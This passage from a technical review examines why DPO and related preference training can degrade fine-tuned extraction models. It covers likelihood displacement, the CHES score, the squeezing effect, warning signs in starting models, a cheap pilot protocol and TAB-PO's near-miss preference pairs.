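Earlier work attributed displacement to small models, answers with many tokens, interference between training examples or the SFT stage. In these experiments, displacement occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one example with one-token answers, and also in models that had no SFT, so none of the four is necessary. IPO, which pushes h in the same direction as DPO, produced similar results.

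### Training to refuse, and refusing less

A second experiment was closer to how teams use DPO. Razin and colleagues tried to make two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a separate model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

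DPO was meant to make the models refuse more often, but it made them refuse less. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on held-out test requests. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain this, because none of the preference pairs rewarded helpfulness.

The starting models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. As with "No" over "Never", training a model to prefer one refusal to another can make an answer that does not refuse more likely. Pairs of extraction lists that share most of their items may carry a similar risk, because both lists show the behaviour that the team wants to keep.

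### Measuring similarity with CHES

For longer answers, the hidden states at each token also matter. Razin and colleagues derived a score from them called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), which estimates how strongly a pair will push its own chosen answer down. Let H+ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and H− the same sum for the rejected answer:

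CHES = H+·H− − H+·H+

A higher score means that the two answers are more similar and that more displacement is expected. The formula resembles the earlier condition on gradients, with hidden states in place of g+ and g−. If H+ = (3, 1) and H− = (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If H− is (1, 2) instead, the score is 5 − 10 = −5, and training on the pair is less likely to lower the probability of its chosen answer.

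CHES is an approximation. The exact formula for longer answers multiplies each inner product of hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2, and CHES replaces every coefficient with 1. In the models and datasets that the researchers checked, a little over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average.

The CHES score was tested by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and training models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen answers lost, while training on low-scoring pairs made the chosen answers more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these losses in this test. The risk therefore depends on how the model represents the two answers, and pairs with nearly identical wording are not always the most dangerous.

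A longer rejected answer raises the CHES score because hidden states in current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another, so the extra tokens add more positive terms. This affects pairs that correct over-extraction, which have a short correct list and a long wrong one. For filtering, the researchers used a version of CHES that replaces the two sums with averages, which removes most of the effect of length.

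They then repeated the refusal experiment with only the 5% of pairs that scored lowest on this version. DPO now raised the refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss also stopped refusal rates from falling, but raised them less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. A filter this strict would leave a small team with little data, since 5% of the 939 pairs in the MeXtract project is about 47. The filtered refusal data consisted mostly of pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. An extraction dataset may contain few pairs whose answers differ so clearly.

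### How pairs change the answers to other inputs

In a real training run, each preference pair also changes the model's answers to other inputs. For single-token answers, Razin and colleagues proved that a pair tends to raise its chosen token and lower its rejected token on another input in proportion to the inner product of the two inputs' hidden states. In the yes-or-no data, these inner products were all positive in all three models, so each pair's influence on other inputs always ran in the same direction as on its own.

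This suggests a second way preference training could lead a model to return an empty list. Suppose a team wants to stop a model from returning too many items. For a sentence with no target item, the chosen answer is the empty list and the rejected answer contains a false item. Training on each pair correctly makes the empty list more likely for that sentence, but also for sentences with similar hidden states, including some that do contain a target item.

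Pairs with a non-empty correct list could have the same effect. In the metformin example, the correct and over-long lists are identical up to *lisinopril*, so the gradients for that shared beginning cancel. At the next token, the correct list closes and the over-long one continues. The pair therefore trains the model to close the list at that point. If the hidden state there resembles the one at the start of a list, the model may also become more likely to output an empty list.

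Both arguments extend a proof about single tokens to longer outputs, so they are conjectures until someone measures the effect in an extraction model. The other tokens in a long output, such as brackets and quotation marks, may also dilute the training signal.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that when training lowers the probability of an answer that was already unlikely, the lost probability tends to go to whichever answer was most likely before. They called this the squeezing effect.

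It follows from softmax. Consider a single prediction, and suppose training could adjust the tokens' scores directly. A step that lowers log π(y−) then reduces the rejected token's score by 1 − π(y−), and raises every other token's score by that token's own probability. The likeliest token gets the largest increase. In this constructed example, the step size is 1 and the four possible answers are A to D:

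| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing D down | 0.893 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| After pushing A down instead | 0.749 | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

D's probability was only 0.01 to begin with, but A's rose by 0.093. Almost all of that increase came from B and C, which were not part of the update. Pushing down the likeliest answer instead raised the probability of all the others. If B were the correct list and A the empty answer, repeatedly pushing down an unlikely wrong answer would shift probability from the correct list to the empty answer.

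Ren and Sutherland proved that in logistic regression, a much simpler model that also ends in softmax, the rejected label always loses probability and the most likely of the other labels always gains it. They describe the other effects as trends. Likely labels tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and the effect is stronger when the model is already confident or the rejected label is very unlikely.

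They looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs on general conversation. During DPO, every type of answer they tracked became less likely, including the chosen answers and paraphrases of them. To find where the probability had gone, they measured the total log-probability of the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen answer. It rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. By comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers from −130 to −90. DPO had made the model much more confident in the outputs that were already most likely, whether or not they were good answers.

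A further experiment by Ren and Sutherland supports this account. They trained one model on both the chosen and the rejected answers during SFT, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. The other answers then lost probability more slowly. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one trained with ordinary SFT. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's responses to the other's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. An extraction team has reason to hesitate before copying the method, because it teaches the model wrong lists that DPO then has to remove.

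Three other papers report similar patterns in different settings. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in logistic regression and warns that the preference margin alone can mislead. *SPS* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning with GRPO, so switching away from DPO may not avoid it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds it in models that process both images and text, and traces it to rejected answers to which the model already assigns a very low probability.

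### Whether squeezing can explain the fall

Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing does not fully explain displacement, because DPO always pushes the chosen answer up while it pushes the rejected answer down. The push towards the chosen token raises its score by 1 − π(y+) and lowers every other token's score by that other token's own probability. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, these probabilities cancel when the push against the rejected token is added. The net change is +1 for the chosen token, −1 for the rejected token and 0 for all others. No third token can therefore gain at the chosen token's expense, so the chosen token never becomes less likely when the hidden state is fixed.

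The pushes no longer cancel exactly in longer answers. Once two lists diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so the pushes act on different predictions. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes and whole sequences are involved. They consider the two accounts compatible and leave a fuller analysis to later work.

The accounts differ on which third answer gains probability. Under squeezing, it is the answer that was already the most likely. In the theory of Razin and colleagues, it depends on the direction of the update and can be an answer that started out unlikely, as the empty answer did in the three-answer example. A team could distinguish between the accounts by recording the probability of the empty answer on the same sentences before and during DPO.

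### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three related tendencies of DPO. The rejected answer's probability drops drastically, training degrades into suppressing rejected answers without improving chosen ones, and probability disperses to answers outside the pairs. Their explanation starts from how the loss L responds to each answer's probability. Writing π+ and π− for the two probabilities, they show that

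(∂L/∂π−) ÷ (∂L/∂π+) = −π+/π−

If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.30 and the rejected one 0.003, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected answer's probability as to the chosen one's. When β is below 1, the sensitivity to the rejected answer's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, while the sensitivity to the chosen answer's probability falls to zero.

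The ratio overstates what happens to the weights. Training changes probabilities through the weights, and a given weight change moves a very small probability very little. The formula for Δθ shows that the two halves of the DPO gradient have equal weight throughout when expressed in log-probabilities. Softmax still leaves an imbalance, because the push on a token's own score is proportional to 1 minus its probability, which is 0.05 for a chosen token at 0.95 and 0.99 for a rejected token at 0.01.

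To show the three tendencies together, Yan and colleagues trained a very small network with 4 possible inputs and 10 possible answers, two of which never appeared in a pair. At first, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later, the chosen answers also became less likely, while the two unseen answers became more likely. The constructed three-answer example follows the same sequence. The researchers caution that their toy model amplifies the effect because it trains on the same pairs for many hundreds of passes, whereas language models often train on each pair once.

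They also tested whether the source of the pairs mattered, using Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. The model's own answers start out more likely than answers from elsewhere, so suppressing them should do less damage. The table shows the percentage of solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets.

| Source of chosen answer | Source of rejected answer | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
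|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| The model | The model | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Reference solution | The model | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| The model | Another model | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Reference solution | Another model | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The results at 13 billion parameters fit the prediction, because both settings with unlikely rejected answers made the model worse. The results at 33 billion fit less well, because the setting in which neither answer came from the model gave the second-best score. Extraction teams often pair a human annotation with the model's own mistake, as in the third row. This pairing hardly changed either model's score.

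### What is missing for extraction

Nobody has traced a collapse on an extraction task to displacement, squeezing or any other cause. The proofs concern single tokens or simplified models, and the measurements come from conversation, refusals, mathematics and toy networks. The dental study does not report how the probabilities Gemma 2 9B assigned to correct and empty answers changed during training. A shift to the empty answer, output in a broken format or lists of the wrong items would each produce a score as low as that model's.

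Finding that the correct answers had become less likely would not prove that this caused the collapse. Razin and colleagues point out that developers have used DPO successfully on many models, and conclude that displacement may often be benign. A diagnosis would also have to identify which answers gained the probability that the correct ones lost, and show that the model recovers when training no longer moves probability to them.

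## Judging the starting model: which conditions predict harm

No known property of a starting model reliably predicts whether DPO will damage it. Researchers have proposed warning signs such as a low task score or strong prior knowledge, but each either fails for some models or is based on results from very few.

### Task score after SFT

Chuang and colleagues applied DPO only to models with a micro or macro F1 above 0.6 after SFT. This threshold was a sensible way to save resources, but it did not reliably protect against collapse, since Gemma 2 9B passed it and then collapsed.

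Gemma had the lowest micro F1 of the five models that passed, at 0.604, but its macro F1 of 0.622 was well above OLMo-2 7B's 0.554. Requiring both scores to exceed 0.6 would have excluded OLMo-2 7B, which gained from DPO, and kept Gemma. A micro F1 threshold of 0.65 would have excluded only Gemma, but that threshold is easy to choose once the failure is known.

Testing the threshold requires DPO scores for models below it, and Chuang and colleagues report none. Their table of running times lists DPO versions of two such models, OLMo-2 13B and Granite 3.1 8B, so they appear to have trained both. If those two models kept their performance after DPO, a low starting score would look less dangerous than the rule implies.

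The text-to-SQL study by Liu and colleagues had no such cut-off, so it allows a rough check. The four models with the lowest accuracy after SFT all lost accuracy in DPO without reasoning, the next four gained, and the two most accurate lost. Most of these changes were under one point and could be due to chance, but they don't support a simple minimum score. A very low score doesn't guarantee harm either. In the study by Savage and colleagues, two models that could barely diagnose the cause of low blood sodium after SFT showed no significant change after DPO.

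Scores from before any fine-tuning are no better as a guide. On the dental notes, the original Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B models looked almost alike:

| | Precision | Recall | Micro F1 | Micro F1 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.510 | 0.803 | 0.624 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.523 | 0.761 | 0.620 | 0.806 |

Chuang and colleagues also had each model write its own prompts and score them on a small set of notes. The ten models ranked in nearly the same order by these F1 scores as by their later performance without fine-tuning (a rank correlation of 0.94 for micro F1, where 1 is perfect agreement). Gemma came third by macro F1. A good test of how well a model extracts may therefore be useless for predicting how it will respond to DPO.

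### Strong prior knowledge

Another possibility is that DPO harms models that already know the subject well. The evidence comes from *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, in which Tanna and Jindal (2026) trained three models on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions with four options each. The models had to write out the answer instead of choosing a letter. For DPO, the chosen answer was the correct option, and the rejected answer was a random wrong option.

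The models were tested on 500 other questions. Their answers were scored on exact match, defined in the study as reproducing the reference answer word for word, and on token F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | Exact match, no training | Exact match, SFT | Exact match, DPO | Token F1, SFT | Token F1, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.560 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.143 |
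| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.565 | 0.775 | 0.630 | 0.134 | 0.099 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.405 | 0.570 | 0.640 | 0.124 | 0.113 |

On exact match, DPO scored 8 points below SFT for Phi-3-mini and 14.5 points below for Qwen, but 7 points above for Llama, the weakest model before training. Tanna and Jindal conclude that the usefulness of a random wrong answer as the rejected example depends on how uncertain the model is before training. A strong model already distinguishes the wrong answer from the right one, so the comparison provides little useful training signal.

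Tanna and Jindal also point to the training loss, which fell to 0.066 for Phi-3-mini and 0.030 for Qwen near step 400 of 2,000, then rose again and levelled off. They read this as reward hacking followed by a loss of variety in the model's answers. At their setting of β = 0.1, a loss of 0.030 on a single pair means that the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown more than 10¹⁵-fold. The pairs had clearly become very easy to separate. That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because they did not train the same models on wrong answers that were harder to tell from the right ones.

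The squeezing effect is another possible explanation. It is stronger when a model is confident and already assigns a low probability to the random wrong option, as a knowledgeable model probably does. Both explanations predict more harm to stronger models, so the results do not distinguish between them.

There are several reasons to be careful with the result itself:

- Each DPO score comes from a single training run, as does Qwen's SFT score. The changes in exact match are larger than the choice of test questions would easily explain, but nobody knows how much they would vary if the models were retrained.
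- Token F1 was lower with DPO than with SFT for all three models, including Llama. On this measure, there is no model that DPO helped.
- The three DPO models scored within 4 points of one another on exact match, while the SFT models were spread over 20 points. Whether DPO looks harmful therefore depends almost entirely on how well SFT had worked.
- Tanna and Jindal do not state whether DPO started from the SFT models. If it started from the original models, the table compares two alternative ways of training them, and DPO improved exact match in all three.

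The two measures also appear inconsistent. An answer that matches the reference word for word has a token F1 of 1, so average token F1 cannot be lower than the exact-match rate. In the table, it is less than a quarter of that rate for every trained model. Perhaps the scoring counted any response that contained the reference answer as an exact match. If so, a longer response would be more likely to count but would have a lower token F1, and longer responses could account for some of Llama's gain.

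### A GRPO collapse at 7 billion parameters

Tanna and Jindal designed their main method around GRPO. Their reward combined a language model's rating of the answer, a small penalty for repetition, and an F1 score for medical concepts. To compute the F1 score, software mapped each answer's terms to codes in a standard medical vocabulary, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" counted as the same concept.

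GRPO worked for the two smaller models. For Phi-3-mini, exact match averaged over three runs rose from 0.680 with SFT to 0.700 with GRPO, a difference within chance. For Llama, it rose from 0.570 to 0.650. Token F1 rose by more than a third in both models. But Qwen2.5-7B collapsed between steps 250 and 500 in every configuration tested, across three learning rates and two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The paper reports no scores for the failed runs, so the depth of the collapse is unknown.

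Tanna and Jindal blame the way the drift penalty enters the loss. They cite a proof that, when the training answers come from an earlier version of the model, a penalty in this form does not limit drift on average. That may be part of the cause, but the smaller models used the same form of penalty and did not collapse. The smaller models were also trained at a higher learning rate than any tried on Qwen, so larger training steps do not explain why the 7B model failed.

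The results from the three models cannot show whether Qwen was fragile because of its size, its prior knowledge or something else. But they show that replacing DPO with GRPO does not by itself remove the risk of collapse.

An F1 reward gives a model nothing to learn from when its answers all score zero. When Tanna and Jindal dropped the language model's rating and kept the concept score with the repetition penalty, Phi-3-mini reached an exact match of only 0.592, below SFT. Early in training, many incoherent answers contained no recognisable concepts and so scored zero. An extraction model that returned only empty lists for texts containing items would face the same problem.

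### Loss of recall during SFT

In the dental study, Gemma was the only one of the ten models to lose recall during SFT, before DPO began. Its recall fell from 0.803 to 0.637, while its precision rose from 0.510 to 0.575. In the other four models that went on to DPO, SFT raised recall by 0.08 to 0.38.

SFT may have made Gemma return an empty list too often, and DPO may then have made the problem worse. Three-quarters of the sentences in the SFT data contained no target item, so the empty list was the most common correct answer. If it had also become Gemma's most likely answer for some sentences that did contain an item, the squeezing effect could have raised its probability further.

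The mix of errors complicates this account. Precision and recall on the test notes let us estimate how many items each SFT model missed, and how many wrong ones it returned, for every 100 items in the notes.

| SFT model | Items missed | Wrong items returned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 47 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 29 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11 | 56 |

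The rejected answers in each model's preference pairs were its own errors. If the training notes produced a similar mix of errors, more of Gemma's pairs would have corrected a missed item, and those pairs should have taught it to extract more. OLMo-2 7B had nearly the same balance of errors and improved.

The link between recall loss and collapse was also noticed only after the collapse. With five models and a dozen scores for each, the failed model will nearly always look unusual on some score. On any one measure, a model picked at random has a 40% chance of being the highest or lowest of the five. The evidence would be stronger if a second model lost recall in SFT and then collapsed. For now, recall loss is a good reason to test a model early, but not enough evidence to reject it.

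### Model size

The best evidence on model size comes from Fodeh and colleagues, who compared preference methods on six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each result is the average of three runs. One task was to assign codes to messages between patients and clinicians and quote the passage behind each code. The other, SciERC, included finding relations between terms in scientific texts. The table shows the change in F1 relative to SFT, in points.

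| Model | Message codes, DPO | Message codes, IPO | Relations, DPO | Relations, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −5.10 | −11.97 | +2.65 | +1.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.70 | −33.95 | −0.19 | +0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +3.37 | −43.83 | −1.33 | −0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.32 | −22.34 | +0.91 | +0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.25 | −66.35 | +0.51 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.29 | −75.17 | +1.20 | +1.03 |

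Model size did not consistently predict harm from DPO. On the broad message codes in the table, DPO hurt the smallest Qwen model most and helped the largest. The Llama models show no such trend, and on relations the order of the Qwen models is reversed. On the finer message sub-codes, the 7B Qwen model lost slightly more than the 1.5B one (1.87 points against 1.55).

Some of the 14B model's gain may also be recovery from a weak start. After SFT, it scored below the 7B model on all three measures of the message task, including 75.69 against 77.39 on the broad codes, so it had more room to improve.

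With IPO, the relationship with size is reversed and the losses are far larger. In both families, each step up in model size brought a larger loss on message codes. Llama 3.3 70B collapsed from 83.69 to 8.52, while Qwen2.5 1.5B still scored 61.43. Results on the other message measures mostly follow the same pattern, except that the largest model lost a little less than the middle one on sub-codes for Qwen and on quoted passages for Llama.

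Under IPO, the same six models stayed within 1.5 points of their SFT scores on relations, so size alone cannot have caused the collapses. Something in the message data, the preference pairs or the training settings must also have contributed, and larger models were more susceptible to it.

Other studies do not reveal a safe model size either. In the dental study, a 9-billion-parameter model collapsed while models of 7, 8 and 14 billion improved. In text-to-SQL without reasoning, the two largest models, with 14 and 15 billion parameters, lost accuracy. All three MeXtract models improved, and the largest had only 3 billion parameters.

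### Starting DPO without SFT

Running DPO on a model that has had no SFT on the task usually gives worse results than SFT. The clearest case in extraction is Hossain and Karmaker's study, where DPO alone scored below SFT in all 16 comparisons.

Feng and Yang found an exception with GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 283,000 examples to classify whether two questions meant the same thing. Each preference pair used the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one.

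| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 89.46 |
| 3 passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
| 9 passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

All four results lie within 0.6 points of each other, and each comes from a single run. SFT before DPO made little difference here, whether it was short or long.

The mathematics of a two-label task explains much of this. Let p be the probability of the correct label, so that the wrong one has probability 1 − p. Feng and Yang write their DPO loss without a reference model:

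−log σ( β [ log p − log(1 − p) ] )

With β = 1, this simplifies to −log p, which is the SFT loss. They used β = 0.2, which changes the size of the training steps but still rewards only a rise in p. With only two possible answers, any probability the wrong label loses must go to the right one, so neither likelihood displacement nor a drift towards an empty answer is possible. An extraction model can produce a vast number of answers, so the result doesn't justify skipping SFT on an extraction task.

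Feng and Yang also started DPO from a weaker SFT model, trained with LoRA. It gained 0.78 points, from 87.70 to 88.48, compared with 0.18 for the stronger, fully fine-tuned model.

Their second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, used far less data. DPO with 65 or 97 preference pairs, one per prompt, raised a measure of text overlap by 0.2 to 0.3 points, about as much as scores varied between random samples from the same model. When they made 325 pairs by reusing the 65 prompts with several rejected answers each, training became unstable and no checkpoint beat the SFT model. The number of distinct inputs may therefore matter more than the number of pairs.

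A small experiment on chat data is consistent with the usual advice to begin with SFT. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, trained OPT-350M and scored its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The combined score was 41% for DPO alone, 52% for SFT alone and 55% for both in sequence. With 50 prompts per measure, the 3-point gap between the last two is well within chance. The DPO model was also trained for half as many passes through the data as the SFT model.

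### The predictors compared

The last column of the table counts the models that had some form of preference training and bear on each predictor.

| Possible warning sign | Support | Counter-evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 below 0.6 after SFT | None, because Chuang and colleagues report no DPO scores below the threshold | Gemma 2 9B passed and collapsed | 5 |
| Low score after SFT, relative to other models | The four weakest text-to-SQL models lost accuracy | The two strongest also lost accuracy | 10 |
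| Strong prior knowledge | Tanna and Jindal: exact match lower than with SFT in two strong models, higher in a weak one | Token F1 lower in all three; single DPO runs; cause untested | 3 |
| Recall falls during SFT | Gemma 2 9B, the only dental model with this sign, collapsed | None yet, but the pattern was found after the collapse | 5, of which 1 had the sign |
| Small size, under DPO | Fodeh and colleagues: Qwen models on message codes | Qwen models on relations; Llama models on both tasks | 6 |
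| Large size, under IPO | Fodeh and colleagues: both families on message codes | No collapse on relations | 6 |
| No SFT before DPO | Hossain and Karmaker; *DiaTool-DPO*; Pant | Feng and Yang, on a two-label task | 8 |

Only the last row justifies a firm rule for extraction, which is to do SFT first. The other rows are weak evidence, so a team will learn more from a short trial of its own model.

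### A cheap pilot

A pilot can detect a collapse with very little data. Suppose an SFT model returns at least one correct item for 60% of the sentences that contain one. If DPO changed nothing, the chance that the model would succeed on two or fewer of 20 such sentences is about 5 in a million. A team could run the pilot as follows:

1. Set aside about 50 notes that played no part in SFT or in building the preference pairs, and check that they include at least 20 sentences with a target item.
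2. Run the SFT model on them with the prompts and decoding method planned for real use.
3. Start DPO with the real pairs and the planned settings, saving a copy of the model every 50 steps or so.
4. Run each saved copy on the same notes. For the sentences that contain an item, count the correct, empty and unreadable outputs.
5. For those sentences, also record the log-probabilities of the correct answer and of the empty answer.
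6. Repeat the run with a different random seed.

Using the real preference pairs in the pilot matters because they may be the source of the harm. The pilot's length also matters. In Tanna and Jindal's experiments, the DPO loss fell sharply near step 400 and GRPO collapsed between steps 250 and 500, so a 100-step pilot would have missed both. If the full run is short, it can serve as the pilot.

Running the saved models takes most of the time. After SFT, Gemma took 12 hours and 43 minutes on one H100 GPU to process the 1,000 dental test notes, or about 46 seconds per note. At that speed, each saved model would take just under 40 minutes to process 50 notes.

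DPO often lowers the probability of the correct answer without harming the output, so a fall in that probability is not enough reason to stop. If the empty answer is gaining probability on sentences that contain an item, the team should test more saved copies of the model from that part of the run. If the model has begun to return empty lists for sentences it used to get right, the team should stop and keep the SFT model while it looks for the cause. A sample this small will not reveal a loss of two or three points.

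## Building preference pairs for extraction

A pilot needs real preference pairs, and extraction pairs look very different from the pairs of chat replies that DPO was designed for. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) found that turning one answer into the other took an average of about 340 to 540 token edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) in several chat datasets. In structured extraction, Fodeh and colleagues often found only one to three token edits. The rejected answer in such a pair is almost right, so nearly all the text that DPO makes less likely is also part of the correct answer.

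### What a near-miss pair trains

Suppose a model must list each drug in a note with the patient's relation to it, and the note reads "Allergic to penicillin, takes metformin." In this invented pair, bold marks the deciding tokens:

Chosen: [{"drug": "penicillin", "status": "**allergy**"}, {"drug": "metformin", "status": "taken"}]

Rejected: [{"drug": "penicillin", "status": "**taken**"}, {"drug": "metformin", "status": "taken"}]

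In an appendix, Fodeh and colleagues work through the DPO gradient for pairs like this one. The two answers are identical up to the first bold word, so their gradient terms cancel there. If the SFT model was unsure about *penicillin*, this pair doesn't directly help. At the bold word, DPO raises the probability of *allergy* and lowers that of *taken*, as the team intended.

The rest of the two answers is identical, but the pushes no longer have to cancel because it follows different text in each answer. The brackets, the field names and the whole metformin record can therefore still affect the update, although they contain nothing to correct. Fodeh and colleagues call this gradient dilution. Tokens that decide the score made up about 20.0% of the correct answers in their clinical data and 13.4% in their scientific data.

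Counting tokens overstates the problem, because a token the model already predicts with confidence has a very small gradient. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient's total size, measured on the model's output scores, as 2(1 − p) for a token with probability p. A bracket at 0.999 contributes 0.002 and a label at 0.40 contributes 1.2, as much as 600 such brackets. Dilution should matter more later in training, once DPO has made the rejected answer's brackets less certain. Fodeh and colleagues measured the gradients and report that a substantial share of the update can go to formatting under DPO and similar losses.

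Their other concern is that a correct token can lose probability while the total margin grows. The DPO margin adds up changes over all tokens, and nothing in it protects any single one. Here is an invented update to the pair above:

| | Change in log-probability, chosen answer | Change in log-probability, rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding label | −0.3 (*allergy*) | −1.2 (*taken*) |
| Everything after it | +0.1 | −0.1 |
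| Total | −0.2 | −1.3 |

Suppose training lowers the probability of the preferred label, *allergy*, from 0.40 to 0.30 and that of the rejected label, *taken*, from 0.50 to 0.15. The margin between their log-probabilities has grown by about 0.9, so the loss has fallen, but labels outside the pair now hold more than half of the probability. A model decoding greedily could write *recommended* if that label's probability is above 0.30.

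Rare labels are most at risk, because the SFT model often predicts them with the least confidence. In the clinical data, the most common sub-code occurs 731 times and the rarest occurs once.

### Near misses under DPO and IPO

The algebra shows only that this erosion can happen. The six-model comparison by Fodeh and colleagues gives some evidence of how often it does. Its two tasks were PV-Miner, the message-coding task, and SciERC, which uses scientific abstracts and also required the models to link mentions of the same concept.

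On PV-Miner's broad codes, the changes under plain DPO ranged from −5.10 to +3.37 points, and some are hard to tell from noise. An earlier version of the paper gives a standard deviation of 10.35 points between SFT runs of Llama 3.1 8B, so the model's 0.25-point gain under DPO can't be distinguished from noise. The 5.10-point loss is more convincing because it occurred in Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose SFT runs varied by only 0.82 points.

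IPO cut Llama 3.1 8B's score by 66.35 points. Noise cannot explain this drop, but poorly chosen settings could. In IPO, β sets the size of the gap that training aims for, so a value that suits DPO may set an unsuitable target. Neither the paper nor its appendices give the settings for the IPO runs. Until someone repeats the runs with known settings, they are weak evidence that IPO itself is unsuited to near misses.

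No loss caused a collapse on SciERC. This counts against gradient dilution as the main cause of the collapses, because formatting makes up an even larger share of SciERC answers, so dilution alone should have hurt performance more on the abstracts than on the messages.

### How TAB-PO builds its pairs and protects uncertain tokens

Fodeh and colleagues designed their own method, TAB-PO, for near-miss pairs. They run the SFT model on validation messages, match its output to the correct records and count which labels it confuses. They then edit correct answers to reproduce those confusions, choosing frequent ones more often. Every rejected answer stays in valid format and contains one of four errors:

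- **A wrong label.** The quoted passage stays the same but its label changes, as with *allergy* and *taken*.
- **A wrong link.** In SciERC, a relation points the wrong way or joins the wrong terms.
- **A missing record.** The answer omits one correct record.
- **An extra record.** The answer includes a record that the text does not support.

TAB-PO also adds a term to the loss, called a barrier. For each token of the chosen answer whose probability is below a threshold τ, the barrier applies the ordinary SFT penalty, −log p. The total loss is the preference loss plus λ times the average of these penalties. With TAB-PO's usual settings of τ = 0.87 and λ = 0.5, *allergy* at a probability of 0.40 would receive a penalty and a bracket at 0.999 would not. The barrier also applies to low-probability tokens before the point where the chosen and rejected answers first differ, where DPO's own pushes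 cancel.

The March 2026 version of the paper reports these F1 scores for four of the models, as averages over five runs with standard deviations:

| Model | Codes, SFT | Codes, TAB-PO | Sub-codes, SFT | Sub-codes, TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 73.40 ± 0.82 | 79.52 ± 1.09 | 66.91 ± 4.69 | 75.22 ± 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.12 ± 0.00 | 81.64 ± 3.02 | 69.64 ± 5.80 | 76.90 ± 1.44 |
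| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.10 ± 10.35 | 82.50 ± 1.12 | 74.46 ± 4.12 | 80.63 ± 1.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.69 ± 2.97 | 84.44 ± 0.91 | 80.13 ± 0.57 | 83.23 ± 2.18 |

The smaller models gained most, and every model gained more on the finer labels than on the broad ones. On SciERC, all six models improved by at least 4.04 points on relations and 6.00 on identifying mentions of the same concept. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), a follow-up for the same task, also reports consistent gains over SFT and other forms of DPO, especially on rare sub-codes.

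These are large gains for a preference stage, but the researchers were testing their own method. They adjusted τ, λ and the mix of rejected answers to suit each SFT model's errors, and may not have tuned the competing losses as carefully. Some of the spreads are also odd. Llama 3.2 3B has a standard deviation of exactly zero over five seeds, which is hard to believe.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the pairs. Lowering τ to 0.25, which leaves most uncertain tokens unprotected, cut F1 from 80.49 to 61.58 on codes and from 78.08 to 48.58 on sub-codes. That code score is below what any of the six models achieved with SFT alone. Raising τ to 0.50 brought code F1 back to 78.50. One likely reason is that greedy decoding always chooses a token with more than half of the probability, so a barrier at 0.50 protects exactly the tokens that are about to be displaced. Quadrupling the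 barrier's weight from 0.5 to 2.0 improved all three PV-Miner scores.

The barrier is SFT on selected tokens, so a run with the barrier and no rejected answers might achieve much of the same gain. The diagnostic tests in the appendix do not include such a run.

### Where to get the rejected answers

Without TAB-PO, a team still needs a source of wrong answers, and the model's own errors are the natural first choice. They are the mistakes that need correcting, and the model already assigns them fairly high probability, which limits the squeezing effect.

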